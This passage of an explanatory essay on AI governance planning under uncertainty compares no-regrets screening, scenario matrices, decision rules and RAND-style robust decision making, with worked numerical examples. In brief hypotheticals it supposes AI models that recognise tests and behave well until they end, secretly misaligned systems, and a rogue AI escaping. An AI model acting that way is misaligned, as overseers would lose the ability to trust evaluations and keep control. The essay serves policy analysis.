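- run wargames and prepare contingency plans;
- set up secure channels for AI companies to report incidents and emerging risks;
- create a coordination hub, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center;
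- work more closely with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain.

The organisers did not give costs for these options, estimate what each would be worth if the risks never appeared, or report any proposals that failed to qualify. In the list, they used the phrase "no-regrets" only for planning and wargames, and noted that no participant necessarily endorsed any option.

This definition also differs from the climate one, which requires a measure to be worthwhile even if the threat never materializes. A town may want a fire brigade whether it expects one fire a year or ten, so it needs no precise forecast, but the brigade would not pay for itself if there were never a fire. Similarly, a new coordination hub could be worth having over a wide range of AI forecasts and still not meet the climate definition. Wargames are more likely to meet it, since they are cheap and officials can use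 the practice in other crises.

Oliver Stephenson, who works on AI policy at the Federation, proposed a more demanding test in a background paper for the meeting. He told policymakers to ask which future each proposal relied on and how well the proposal would hold up if that future did not arrive. He warned that some measures might be essential if AGI is imminent but unnecessary or counterproductive if AI develops gradually. Nobody appears to have applied his questions to the six options.

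### Agreement between opponents

A planner can also look for goals that people with opposed expectations agree on. If one person expects superintelligence within ten years and another expects decades of ordinary progress, each can judge how well a goal would work in the scenario she has studied most. A planner who imagines both futures alone will probably judge goals less well in the one she doesn't believe in.

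The clearest example is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article in Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. Their three co-authors helped write *AI 2027*. When the joint article appeared, these co-authors' median dates for AI that can do virtually everything people can ranged from 2030 to 2035.

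The two camps agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should regularly examine their systems. They also agreed that whistleblowers need stronger protection, that governments should build the expertise to follow developments in AI, and that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. Both camps thought that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that governments should watch for companies making rapid, secret advances through automated research.

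This is useful evidence for transparency and government expertise, which also appear on the Institute for Progress list. Both camps expect these goals to help, so V is probably positive in two very different scenarios. The article provides much less evidence on whether the goals are worth their costs, because it includes no budgets or ranking.

The camps can also support the same goal for different reasons, which matters when funding is limited. Both want ways to control AI systems that would work even if alignment fails. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such controls to help manage AI's effects, while *AI 2027* predicts that they will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Their agreement on the goal therefore does little to help a funder choose between control and alignment research.

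Some of the common ground also concerned the near future, and forecasts have changed since. In November 2025, all five authors thought AI that could do virtually everything people can would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project put the chance of a similar milestone before 2028 at about even. The authors presented their policy ideas as sensible in any future, so the change doesn't refute those ideas, but a new attempt might produce a different list.

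Such agreement sets only a minimum, and either side may want far more. By July 2026 the AI Futures Project was calling for the United States and China to cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier research, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the group also rejects the view that society should prepare only for sufficiently immediate risks. A planner who kept only the joint list would leave out what one camp considers most important.

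*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), written for RAND, takes a broader approach. It names two interdependent conditions for humanity to benefit from AI: people must keep meaningful control over their lives as they live alongside AI, and rival powers must have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper, highlights its claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they lose the capacity for self-determination.

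These aims are reasonable but rule out very few policies. Supporters of faster AI development and supporters of a moratorium could both claim to be protecting human control. The paper is also one team's proposal for common ground, whereas the *Asterisk* article records terms that the opponents themselves accepted. The paper is better evidence of a shared purpose than of support for any particular goal.

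Political agreement is even weaker evidence. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcaster Rob Wiblin says there are probably majorities in both American parties for stronger export controls on China, which fared worst under the five criteria. Both parties could support these controls to stay ahead of China without having considered how they would work in different AI scenarios. Wiblin also notes that winning enough votes to override a presidential veto might require weakening AI rules until they were not especially useful.

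### What else the money could have done

The most serious objection to no-regrets screening concerns opportunity cost, the value of what the planner gives up by choosing one goal over another. Suppose she can carry out only one of two projects. The numbers are illustrative and all in the same units.

| Project | Cost | Benefit if the risk never appears | Benefit if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training for officials | 80 | 90 | 200 |
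| Emergency response system | 80 | 40 | 1,000 |

Training passes the no-regrets test and the response system fails it, but the response system has the higher expected net value if the risk has a 10% chance of appearing. Its expected net value is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,000 − 80 = 56 units, compared with 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 200 − 80 = 21 for training. The response system is the better choice whenever the chance of the risk is above about 6%.

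Political attention and skilled staff are limited too. Eight of the Institute for Progress recommendations name Congress as one of the bodies that should act. One recommendation funds CAISI, and six others give it a role in further work, from writing risk guidelines to running prize competitions. Each task may be low-regret on its own, but the same group of at most a few hundred people would have to do them all. Approving the 23 measures individually therefore does not show that the government should attempt them all at once.

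Climate researchers Robert Wilby and Suraje Dessai raise a similar problem in *Robust adaptation to climate change* (2010). They prefer the term "low regret" because measures to adapt to the climate usually involve opportunity costs or other trade-offs. A defender of the screen can reply that it was only meant to remove bad options before a fuller comparison. That reply is fair if the comparison follows and includes the goals that failed the screen. If it left them out, the response system would be dropped before anyone compared it with training.

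### A preference for small measures

No-regrets screening tends to favour modest projects, because expensive ones rarely pay for themselves if the risk never appears. A government that adopted only the measures that pass would also spend nothing extra because of the risk, since each of those measures was worth taking anyway. Critics made this complaint about American climate policy around 1990, when the George H. W. Bush administration called its approach "no regrets".

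Another concern is that the test can reject large measures that may be needed. Robert Kates, William Travis and Thomas Wilbanks argued in 2012 that some places face such large climate risks that small adjustments to existing practice will not be enough, and that people there may need to change how they live, or move. A two-year pause in frontier AI research is similar. If the danger is real, a pause might be worth far more than another round of wargames, but if there is no danger, it would delay useful technology for nothing. Because of that possible delay, the pause would fail the test whether or not it was the right policy.

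One reply is that small measures can make large ones possible. Fist and colleagues say that without preparation now, the government could not carry out their preferred form of pacing. Clark (2026) similarly says in *Import AI 468* that the recommendations would give countries more options. The argument applies well to verification, because research on how to check a rival's data centres costs little compared with a pause, and governments may be unable to agree to a pause without it.

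In *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), Matt Chessen of RAND examines seven large strategies, including a moratorium and all-out acceleration, and argues that each relies on unsettled assumptions. That is a good reason to be careful with a pause, but it doesn't justify excluding one because of the scenario in which it is least useful.

### Which form the risk takes

The no-regrets test distinguishes a future with the risk from one without it, but assesses goals only in the future without it. A goal can therefore pass the test and still do harm if the risk takes a particular form.

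Planners often treat protection against today's droughts and floods as a no-regrets way to prepare for climate change, but Lisa Dilling and colleagues argued in *The dynamics of vulnerability* (2015) that it will not always prepare people for the changes ahead. A levee, for instance, may pay for itself by stopping ordinary floods. But if people build behind it because they feel protected, a flood high enough to overtop it will do more damage than it would have before the levee was built.

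Wider use of AI could work in the same way. It has clear benefits if AI stays harmless, and it may help if the danger is cyberattacks, because defenders would have better tools. But if AI systems are secretly misaligned, wider use gives them access to more of the economy. The *Asterisk* article supports wider use but reduces this danger by opposing autonomous control of critical systems. A planner who adopted only the first position would lose that protection.

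RAND gives a similar warning about large policies. An American moratorium might prevent a rogue AI from escaping but let China or another country race ahead, while an American crash programme might secure a lead but increase global instability. Mitre advises considering five national security problems and not concentrating too heavily on any one.

The remedy is to calculate V in s₀ and then in at least one scenario for each major form of the risk. This makes the screen slower, but a planner with forty goals can limit the extra work to those that pass in s₀. RAND (2026) proposes making society's ability to recover from shocks the central aim of AI policy, because experts disagree so strongly about AI's future. Many measures that serve this aim also need to be tested in the extra scenarios, because they address only specific forms of the risk. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example,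 does nothing to stop a cyberattack.

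## Scoring goals in a scenario matrix

A scenario matrix is a table of results from testing several goals in several forms of the risk. It has a row for each goal, a column for each scenario, and the value difference V(g,s) in each cell. A planner then needs a decision rule to rank the goals. The common rules often give different rankings for the same table, so it helps to know what kind of goal each one ranks highly.

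### An invented example

The scores below are invented value differences, net of cost.

| Goal | Short timelines, hard alignment | Short, easy | Long, hard | Long, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: State testing staff | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B: Tighter chip export controls | 7 | 6 | −3 | −2 |
| C: Treaty-verification research | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |

The testing staff help a little in every scenario. The export controls help most when timelines are short, because they protect an American lead through the decisive years. Over a longer period, they push China to build its own chip industry and damage the relations a treaty would depend on. Verification research takes years to produce anything usable, so it is most useful when timelines are long and alignment is hard, which gives governments a reason to sign a treaty.

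### Five ways to read the table

One goal dominates another if it scores at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. A planner can drop a dominated goal without deciding which scenarios are likely. Here, A and C both dominate doing nothing, which scores 0 in every scenario. But no goal dominates another, so she needs a rule for weighing better scores in some scenarios against worse scores in others.

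Maximin picks the goal whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 1 for A, −3 for B and 0 for C, so maximin picks A.

To apply minimax regret, the planner subtracts each score from the best score in its column. The difference is the regret. The planner then picks the goal whose largest regret is smallest.

| Goal | Short, hard | Short, easy | Long, hard | Long, easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
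| A | 5 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| C | 7 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

C is the best choice under this rule. A never does harm, but it scores 8 points lower than verification research in the long, hard world.

Expected value weights each score by the probability of its scenario. With equal probabilities, the expected values are 1.75 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. If the planner gives the two short-timeline scenarios 0.3 each and the two long ones 0.2 each, B ranks first with 2.9, followed by C with 2.5 and A with 1.8. As long as hard and easy alignment are equally likely, B overtakes C when the chance of short timelines passes 4/7, or about 57%. Two planners using the same table would therefore choose opposite policies towards China if one put that chance at 50% and the other at 60%.

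The last rule counts the scenarios in which a goal reaches a threshold. It is the simplest form of robust satisficing. If the threshold is 2, A reaches it in three scenarios and the other goals in two each. If the threshold is 3, B ranks first with two scenarios, and A never reaches it.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst score (maximin) | 1 | −3 | 0 | A |
| Number of scores of 2 or more | 3 | 2 | 2 | A |
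| Largest regret (minimax regret) | 8 | 12 | 7 | C |
| Expected value, equal weights | 1.75 | 2 | 3 | C |
| Expected value, weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 | B |

Real planning problems produce the same kind of disagreement. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) notes that recent studies had ranked the same options differently depending on the measure of robustness. It develops a framework to explain when measures agree and tests it on cases from Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five measures on a European energy policy and recommends using more than one. It finds it especially useful to report a policy's average separately from its spread. In the invented table, that would mean reporting that C averages 3 and ranges from 0 to 9, while A averages 1.75 and ranges from 1 to 2. A minister can see from those figures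 how much of the average she would give up for safety, which a single rank would not show.

### Caution and probability

Maximin amounts to extreme caution. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show this with a utility function, a formula for how much a planner cares about each outcome:

u(z) = 1 − e^(−kz)

Here z is the score, and a larger k means more aversion to bad results. As k grows, the worst scenario comes to outweigh the others, however small its probability, as long as it isn't zero. With equal weights, a planner with k = 0.1 would still choose C from the invented table. With k = 1, she would choose A, which is also the choice under maximin.

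Maximin's result also depends on whether the cells hold value differences or total outcomes. Suppose the short, hard world is 100 points worse than the others whatever anyone does. The total outcomes in that column would be −98 for A, −93 for B and −100 for C. Every goal would have its worst outcome there, so maximin would now pick B. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst world might welcome that. But maximin would still choose by this column alone even if the goals differed there by a hundredth of a point and by dozens of points elsewhere.

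Minimax regret avoids the problem because if every outcome in a column falls by 100, so does the best one, and the regrets stay the same. Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random problems with three options, two equally likely scenarios, and costs drawn between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the rule that minimises the worst cost (maximin applied to costs) and 0.329 under minimax regret. This small advantage on artificial problems doesn't show which rule would do better on AI policy.

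Public bodies like minimax regret because it gives them a clear procedure and doesn't require them to defend a probability. Great Britain was using the rule to decide how much conventional electricity capacity to secure several years ahead when Zachary (2016) examined it in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*. Some of the uncertainty was about political decisions nobody had made yet, and officials may be reluctant to guess what their own government will do.

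*The Scenario Culture* (2019) objects to what looks like a deliberate effort to avoid attaching probabilities to scenarios, and argues that decision makers should justify their choices more scientifically. An older theoretical objection rests on the statistician Leonard Savage's 1954 proof that anyone whose choices satisfy certain conditions acts as if she had probabilities and maximised expected utility. A planner who uses minimax regret must break at least one of those conditions. The economist Jörg Stoye later listed eight different conditions that together imply minimax regret, so the dispute is partly about which conditions a reasonable planner should accept.

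Anderson and Zachary describe a middle course between assigning exact probabilities and assigning none, in which a planner sets limits on the probabilities and judges each option by its worst expected result within them. Suppose she says only that each of the four scenarios has at least a 10% chance. The worst case for a goal then puts the remaining 60% on the scenario where it scores lowest, which gives A 1.3, C 1.2 and B −1. If she raises the minimum to 15%, C moves ahead with 1.8, against 1.45 for A and 0 for B. This approach seems to suit AI timelines better than either extreme, because few forecasters could defend a chance of exactly 30%, but many would agree that short and long timelines should both get a chance above zero.

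### When an unwanted goal changes the winner

Minimax regret has a stranger defect, which Savage's critics noticed early. Adding a new option can change how it ranks the existing ones. Suppose someone adds a fourth goal to the invented table, Goal D, which is an immediate halt to training frontier models. It scores 12 if timelines are short and alignment is hard, and −5 in each of the other scenarios, where it delays useful technology or uses up political support too soon.

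None of the rules in the table picks D, whose largest regret, 14, is the worst of the four. But adding D raises the best score in the first column to 12, which increases the regret of A, B and C there. The largest regret rises from 7 to 12 for C and from 8 to 10 for A, and stays at 12 for B. Minimax regret now picks A instead of C, although the scores of A and C have not changed.

Even more oddly, minimax regret selects A when all four goals are compared together, but ranks A below each of the others when only two are compared. In other cases, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle, so that the planner prefers a first option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

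An official who wants testing staff could exploit this by proposing the halt with no intention of pursuing it. Anderson and Zachary raise the same concern about firms that submit projects to a public planner. Maximin, expected value and the threshold count avoid the problem because they score each goal using only its own row. A planner who still wants to use minimax regret should settle the list of goals before anyone scores them, remove those that nobody would carry out, and check whether the winner changes when she drops each losing goal in turn.

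### Scenarios that decide the result

A matrix with many columns can look more thorough than it is, because a few columns may determine the result. In the original invented table, the largest regrets for A and B come from the long, hard scenario, and the largest for C comes from the short, hard one. Deleting both easy-alignment columns would not change the three maximum regrets that minimax regret compares.

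Zachary proved a general version of this for choices about a single quantity, such as how much electricity capacity to buy. If the cost in each scenario follows a convex curve (roughly, a bowl shape), two scenarios always determine the answer. The rest have no influence unless one of them becomes more extreme than those two. A government deciding how many testers to hire could commission twenty scenarios and find that only two affect the number. With n quantities to choose, at most n + 1 scenarios matter. Anderson and Zachary conclude that minimax rules often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

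Maximin is just as sensitive to an added scenario. Suppose the planner adds a fifth scenario in which models recognise when they are being tested and behave well until the test is over. The state testers approve a dangerous system, and companies trust it more because of the approval. A scores −4 in this scenario, while B and C score 1 each. Under maximin, A falls from first place to last, and C moves into first with a worst score of 0. Under the threshold count, A still wins, with three scores of 2 or more out of five. That rule treats a score of −4 the same as a score of 1, so it can hide a serious harm.

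The planner should therefore find the columns that determine which goal wins and spend most of her time on them. For maximin and minimax regret, she can find them by deleting one column at a time and checking whether the winning goal changes. For expected value, she can check how much each probability would have to change for another goal to win.

### Twenty policy options for Europe

In 2026 CFG used its five scenarios to choose policies for Europe. CFG's *AI Preparedness* describes how seven of its staff independently assessed more than forty options, drawn mainly from its earlier research. They scored each option from 1 to 3 on urgency, political tractability, and difficulty of implementation. They assessed robustness in words, noting the scenarios in which the option would be especially valuable and any in which it could backfire. Each assessor also recorded their confidence in recommending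 each option and named a personal top ten.

CFG kept the twenty options that performed strongly across scenarios, giving extra weight to high confidence and top-ten votes. It flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three of the seven saw significant downsides in particular scenarios or noted that its value depended heavily on the scenario. Flagged options needed closer attention but were not ruled out.

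The published grades for three of the twenty show what a reader can learn from this.

| Option | Plateau | Big AI | Arms Race | Diplomacy | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire AI experts into government | Valuable | Important | Essential | Vital | Essential |
| Research to protect models from misuse | Critical | Less urgent | Essential | Enables joint safety work | Highly valuable |
| Make European industries essential to AI supply chains | Useful | Most valuable | Important | Gives a negotiating position | Less relevant |

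The grades are useful for comparing scenarios along a row. For example, protecting models from misuse matters most to CFG in Plateau, where anyone can download capable models, and less in Big AI, where companies already restrict access. Comparing entries down a column is much harder. "Most valuable" means that the industrial option does better in Big AI than in other scenarios, but not necessarily better there than hiring experts. CFG also does not say whether "critical" is higher than "essential", or whether "less urgent" means less valuable or only that action can wait.

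Without comparable grades, nobody can calculate regret or expected value. Maximin doesn't work either, because none of the twenty robustness summaries contains a negative grade, though the discussions of individual options do mention possible harms. The selection process could explain the lack of negative grades, since CFG set out to drop options that depended heavily on one scenario. But CFG has not published the scenario grades of the rejected options, so readers can't check whether the assessors ever used the bottom of the scale. "Less relevant" might mean a small benefit, no benefit, or a harm that the assessors thought minor.

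The rule for flags could also miss real dangers. Suppose an option has a serious downside in one scenario and each assessor has a 30% chance of noticing it. If they notice independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them does, but only a 35% chance that three or more do. The threshold makes sense for filtering out eccentric objections, but it works badly when only one or two assessors have the specialist knowledge needed to see the problem. Publishing every downside that anyone named, with the number of people who named it, would take little effort.

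### Goals that depend on one another

CFG says that its twenty options form a system and should not be treated as a "menu for cherry-picking". For example, a proposed international research institute, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, would need the computing power that another option, special zones for data centres, is meant to supply. CFG still had its staff assess the options one at a time, and acknowledges that this method does not capture how one option's value depends on whether others go ahead.

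For example, suppose that in some scenario the zones alone are worth 2 points, the institute alone is worth 0, and the two together are worth 7. An assessor who imagines building the institute by itself gives it 0. Another, who assumes the zones already exist, gives it 5. Both have judged correctly, but their average of 2.5 isn't the institute's value either with or without the zones.

The practical scores have the same weakness. CFG rates stronger European leverage over the semiconductor industry as moderately tractable and moderately difficult. But it also argues that this leverage is not credible unless Europe reduces its dependence on foreign energy, which it rates as low in tractability and high in difficulty. If that argument is right, the ratings for useful leverage should be closer to those for energy than to the ones CFG gave.

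The remedy is to give packages of options their own rows. Twenty options form more than a million possible packages, too many to score, but CFG has already grouped its options under three aims: competitiveness, digital sovereignty and global governance. Those groups form only seven packages, counting each group alone, each pair, and all three together. Scoring these in five scenarios would fill 35 cells and show whether carrying out only part of the programme is as useless as CFG fears.

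### Three strategies across timelines and alignment difficulty

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* applies a matrix to whole strategies. It considers three:

- **Cooperative Development:** national and international rules keep trustworthy developers ahead, and they use aligned AI to strengthen everyone's defences.
- **Strategic Advantage:** the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first.
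- **Global Moratorium:** governments jointly stop or slow development above a certain level of capability, mainly by controlling computing power.

The authors set out their preferences on a heat map of timelines against alignment difficulty. In three broad bands for each, their written account comes to roughly this:

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic Advantage, or a moratorium if timelines are extremely short | Cooperative Development | Cooperative Development |
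| Moderate | Strategic Advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative Development with stronger oversight, or Strategic Advantage | Cooperative Development |
| Hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative Development |

No strategy is best in every cell. When timelines are very short, the authors think the incentives to race or break agreements are too strong for cooperation. When alignment is very hard, stopping is better than winning the race, and it makes little difference who wins because nobody can control what they build. Timelines longer than twenty years would leave time for cooperation to mature and perhaps for a new approach to alignment, but an early moratorium would give up the benefits of AI in the meantime.

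The map leaves out how hard it would be to get governments to adopt each strategy, which limits what a planner can learn from it. The authors treat all three strategies as feasible in principle, but judge Cooperative Development the easiest to get adopted and a moratorium the hardest. Suppose a moratorium would be worth 9 points in some cell and cooperation 3, but campaigners have a 10% chance of securing the moratorium and a 40% chance of securing cooperation. If failure is worth nothing either way, campaigning for cooperation has the higher expected value, 1.2 points against 0.9. A half-enforced moratorium could even have negative value if it slowed only the most careful developers.

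They also assume that the reader finds the three strategies about equally attractive before considering timelines or alignment, an assumption they call "unrealistic". They themselves think Cooperative Development carries the fewest risks of its own and should be the default where it can work, whereas Strategic Advantage puts great power in the hands of one project. A reader who thinks racing is likely to cause a war should score Strategic Advantage lower in every cell, and it would then lose the cells where it had only a small lead. That reader should still object to racing less when timelines are short and alignment is easy than when timelines are long or alignment is hard.

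The map shows only which strategy comes first in each cell, so a planner who is unsure which cell she is in can't use it to calculate expected values. Suppose timelines are short and alignment has an 80% chance of being easy and a 20% chance of being hard. Racing is worth 5 points if alignment is easy and −50 if it is hard, while a moratorium is worth 0 if alignment is easy and 10 if it is hard. The map would show racing as the best strategy in the more likely cell. But racing has an expected value of −6 and a moratorium has an expected value of 2, because racing loses far more in the hard case than it gains in the easy one. If the paper reported the estimated margins between strategies, readers could do this calculation with their own probabilities.

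### How far to trust the scores

The rules require different kinds of scores. Dominance requires only that a planner can rank the goals within each scenario. For a threshold count, she must judge whether each cell passes. Maximin requires a scale on which "bad" means the same in every column. For minimax regret and expected value, a difference of 3 points must also mean the same in every scenario, so that losing 3 in one offsets gaining 3 in another. Planners who fill the cells by intuition can often meet the first two requirements, but they should be wary of assuming they meet the last. For example, they can more easily judge that verification research beats testing staff in the long, hard world than that it does so by 8 points.

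Small scoring errors also affect the rules differently. Suppose each score in the original invented table is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, and the errors are independent. Leaving ties aside, the choice would change about 30% of the time under minimax regret, about 13% under maximin, and about 6% under equal-weight expected value. Expected value is steadier here because errors in different cells partly cancel out, while the other two rules depend on one or two cells. These figures are specific to this table, but a planner can run the same check on her own table in a few minutes with a spreadsheet.

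This check assumes that errors are random, which is doubtful when one team fills in the whole table. People often score goals they proposed themselves, and their enthusiasm may raise every score in a goal's row. If a team that favoured testing staff gave A two extra points in each scenario, A would win under every rule in the results table, with either set of weights. A reader might take the agreement among all five results as strong evidence for A, even though they would all share the same bias. CFG's seven assessors worked independently, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but they came from one organisation and had probably read much of the same research.

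A planner would do better to ask people with opposed expectations, like the two camps in the *Asterisk* article, to score the same cells before they discuss them. If their scores for a cell differ, she should record both and check whether the choice of goal depends on which one she uses. She should also ask each scorer to name the goal's worst plausible effect and explain in a sentence how it would come about, because people rarely volunteer negative scores for policies they support.

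This much care is practical only for a small table. If CFG's seven assessors had each considered forty options in all five scenarios, they would have made 1,400 judgements, far too many to defend one by one.

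## Robust decision making by simulation

A computer can make millions of such judgements if someone first writes down how a policy leads to an outcome. Robust decision making (RDM), which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed around the turn of the millennium, uses this idea. Analysts build a simulation, run each proposed policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. The planner then revises the policy and the analysts test it again. Ordinary policy analysis, by contrast, starts with a forecast and uses it to choose a policy.

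### Setting up the simulation

The analysts begin with four lists: the uncertainties the planner can't control, the policy levers she can use, the relationships that connect both to outcomes, and the measures of success. A very small version for the government testing body might look like this.

| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | Years until transformative AI; years needed to hire staff; months between major new models; months needed to write tests for a new model |
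| Levers | Pay; size of the test-writing team |
| Relationships | Higher pay shortens hiring; a larger team writes tests faster; tests are out of date once the next model appears |
| Measure of success | The body is at work, with up-to-date tests, before transformative AI arrives |

In one future, transformative AI arrives in six years, hiring takes three years, developers release a major model every four months, and new tests take six months to write. The staff are in place with three years to spare, but the next model always appears before the tests for the last one are ready, so the plan fails. If a larger team could write the tests in three months, the plan would succeed. The larger team would not help if transformative AI arrived in two years, because the body would still be hiring.

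The analysts repeat this calculation for many combinations of inputs. RDM researchers call each combination a future and keep the word "scenario" for a group of similar futures. The analysts can't run every combination, since 16 inputs with three levels each would make about 43 million. They often use Latin hypercube sampling instead. For 500 runs, the computer divides each input's range into 500 equal slices, picks one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random. This covers the whole range of every input but leaves most combinations untested.

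Some simulations are too slow to run thousands of times. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) addresses this problem for a power sector model by running it a limited number of times and using the results to train emulators, which are fast approximations of the model. The emulators then predict how packages of Indian energy policies would perform in thousands of technical, economic and political contexts.

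### Describing the failures

Suppose the model of the testing body had more inputs, and the plan failed in 200 of 1,000 runs. A minister could do little with a list of 200 failures. Scenario discovery replaces the list with a short description of when the plan fails, such as "timelines under four years and a new model at least every three months".

The usual tool is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), an algorithm that searches for a "box", a set of simple input ranges containing most of the failures. PRIM starts with a box that holds all 1,000 runs and tries cutting a thin slice, perhaps 5% of the runs, from either end of each input's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest failure rate among the remaining runs. For example, cutting the 50 runs with the longest timelines might remove only one failure, leaving 199 in 950 runs, or 20.9%. Cutting the 50 runs with the slowest hiring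 might remove 15 failures, leaving 185 in 950, or 19.5%. PRIM would cut the long timelines and repeat the search on the smaller box. It is "patient" because each cut is small, so one poor cut has little effect on the result.

The result is a series of shrinking boxes, and the analyst chooses one using two measures:

coverage = failures in the box ÷ all failures

density = failures in the box ÷ all runs in the box

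If a box of 160 runs holds 120 of the 200 failures, its coverage is 120/200 = 60% and its density is 120/160 = 75%. The plan fails in 20% of all runs, so failure is nearly four times as common inside the box as it is overall. The other 80 failures are scattered among the 840 runs outside the box.

A larger box usually has higher coverage and lower density, as these illustrative figures show.

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
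|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 300 | 165 | 82.5% | 55% |
| Medium | 160 | 120 | 60% | 75% |
| Small | 80 | 72 | 36% | 90% |

A planner who wants early warning of trouble might prefer the large box and accept some false alarms. One who wants to know why the plan fails would learn more from the small box, where it fails in nearly every run. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, adds a third aim, interpretability, which means using few boxes and few inputs to define each. A box with limits on nine inputs might fit the failures very well but would be hard to remember in a meeting.

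If several things can go wrong, the analyst can set aside the runs in her chosen box and search again among the rest. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) points out that the same method can also identify futures in which a policy does exceptionally well compared with the alternatives. Searching for such futures would suit a goal with uneven results, such as tighter chip export controls.

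A density of 75% means that the plan failed in 75% of the simulated runs that met those conditions. Because the analysts chose which futures to run, this does not mean that the plan has a 75% chance of failing if those conditions arise.

### Water supply in southern California

In 2007, David Groves and Robert Lempert of RAND published one of the first applications of scenario discovery. Helgeson describes their case, a simplified version of the water supply problem for cities on California's south coast. They simulated water use from 2000 to 2030 with a model that had 16 uncertain inputs, covering population, behaviour and the economy. They held other factors fixed, including the climate, to keep the problem manageable.

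The study compared 24 strategies, each a different mix of new supply projects and more efficient water use, across 500 futures. The base plan was the strategy that did best if demand followed the state's own projections. It counted as a failure in any future where its regret, meaning how much more it cost than the cheapest strategy, exceeded a set amount.

Two boxes best summarized the failures. The base plan built more supply than the region needed in "Soft Landing" and too little in "Rapid Growth". Only three of the 16 inputs defined the boxes, so a water manager could concentrate on those: population growth, the water people save without the agency's help, and the cost of efficiency measures.

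Together, the two boxes covered 75% of the failures. Their densities were 63% and 61%, meaning that more than a third of the runs in each box were successes. These percentages were estimates, based on only 500 points sampled across 16 dimensions.

Helgeson also warns that the boxes, which describe where the base plan fails, may be a poor guide to any other plan. Analysts can address this by repeating the search with each serious alternative as the base plan. For AI policy, that would mean mapping the failures of a proposed moratorium as carefully as those of the policy already in place.

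### Revising the plan and comparing trade-offs

The California case was a simplified demonstration, so it shows how to find a plan's weaknesses more clearly than it shows what planners do next. A natural revision would be to build the cheapest projects first and delay the rest until population growth is clearer. The analysts would then test the revised plan against the same futures and look for new failures.

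In a later study of the Colorado River for the US Bureau of Reclamation, analysts calculated the best package of projects for each of many futures, then sorted the projects by how often they appeared in those packages. They designed strategies that began with the projects found in most packages and added others depending on how conditions developed. RDM's developers say this helped parties with competing claims on the river agree on where they were vulnerable and how to respond. In North Carolina, a similar study helped four neighbouring cities coordinate their water plans and replace fixed operating rules with triggers based on the current risk of a shortage.

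The Colorado approach would help analysts choose intermediate goals. If hiring government testers appeared in the best package in 90% of futures and export controls in 40%, hiring testers would be the natural first step. But some goals are worthless alone, like the research institute without computing power, so the analysts should check that the first steps are still worth taking if the later ones never happen.

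RDM also requires a way to compare policies that fail in different futures. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) use as their example a climate policy study by David Robalino and Lempert that compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology, and a combination of the two. The study's model had 30 uncertain inputs, and a search algorithm chose 1,611 futures to represent the possible combinations of input values.

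Taxes alone did best when climate damage was low and businesses adopted new technology fairly easily, and the combination did best in most other conditions. Choosing the combination when taxes alone were better led to only slightly worse results, but the opposite mistake could lead to much worse ones.

Robalino and Lempert then drew a chart with the probability of high climate damage on one axis and the probability of serious obstacles to new technology on the other. A line divided the chart into an area where taxes alone were better and a larger area where the combination was better. Readers who disagreed about the probabilities could find their positions on the chart and see whether the disagreement affected the choice. Finally, they had a computer search the inputs they had not yet examined for futures that would overturn their conclusion. The search ran for most of the time they spent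 writing the paper and found none.

### How far the method has reached AI governance

Max Reddel proposed using these tools for AI in a 2022 talk in Berlin, which became the article *Model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*. The article is part of a two-part series, *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, that introduces the methods and then considers how AI governance researchers could use them. At the time, nobody had tried this, and models of AI governance mostly came from game theory and standard macroeconomics.

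Little seems to have changed by 2026, when someone who posted a project proposal online knew of no one applying this kind of modelling to AI governance. The proposal is for a shared simulation that could generate tens of thousands of futures and that think tanks could adapt to test their own plans. Its author thinks AI governance has too many interacting factors for traditional scenario planning, but concedes that this assumption needs testing, as does the assumption that think tanks have time to use the tool.

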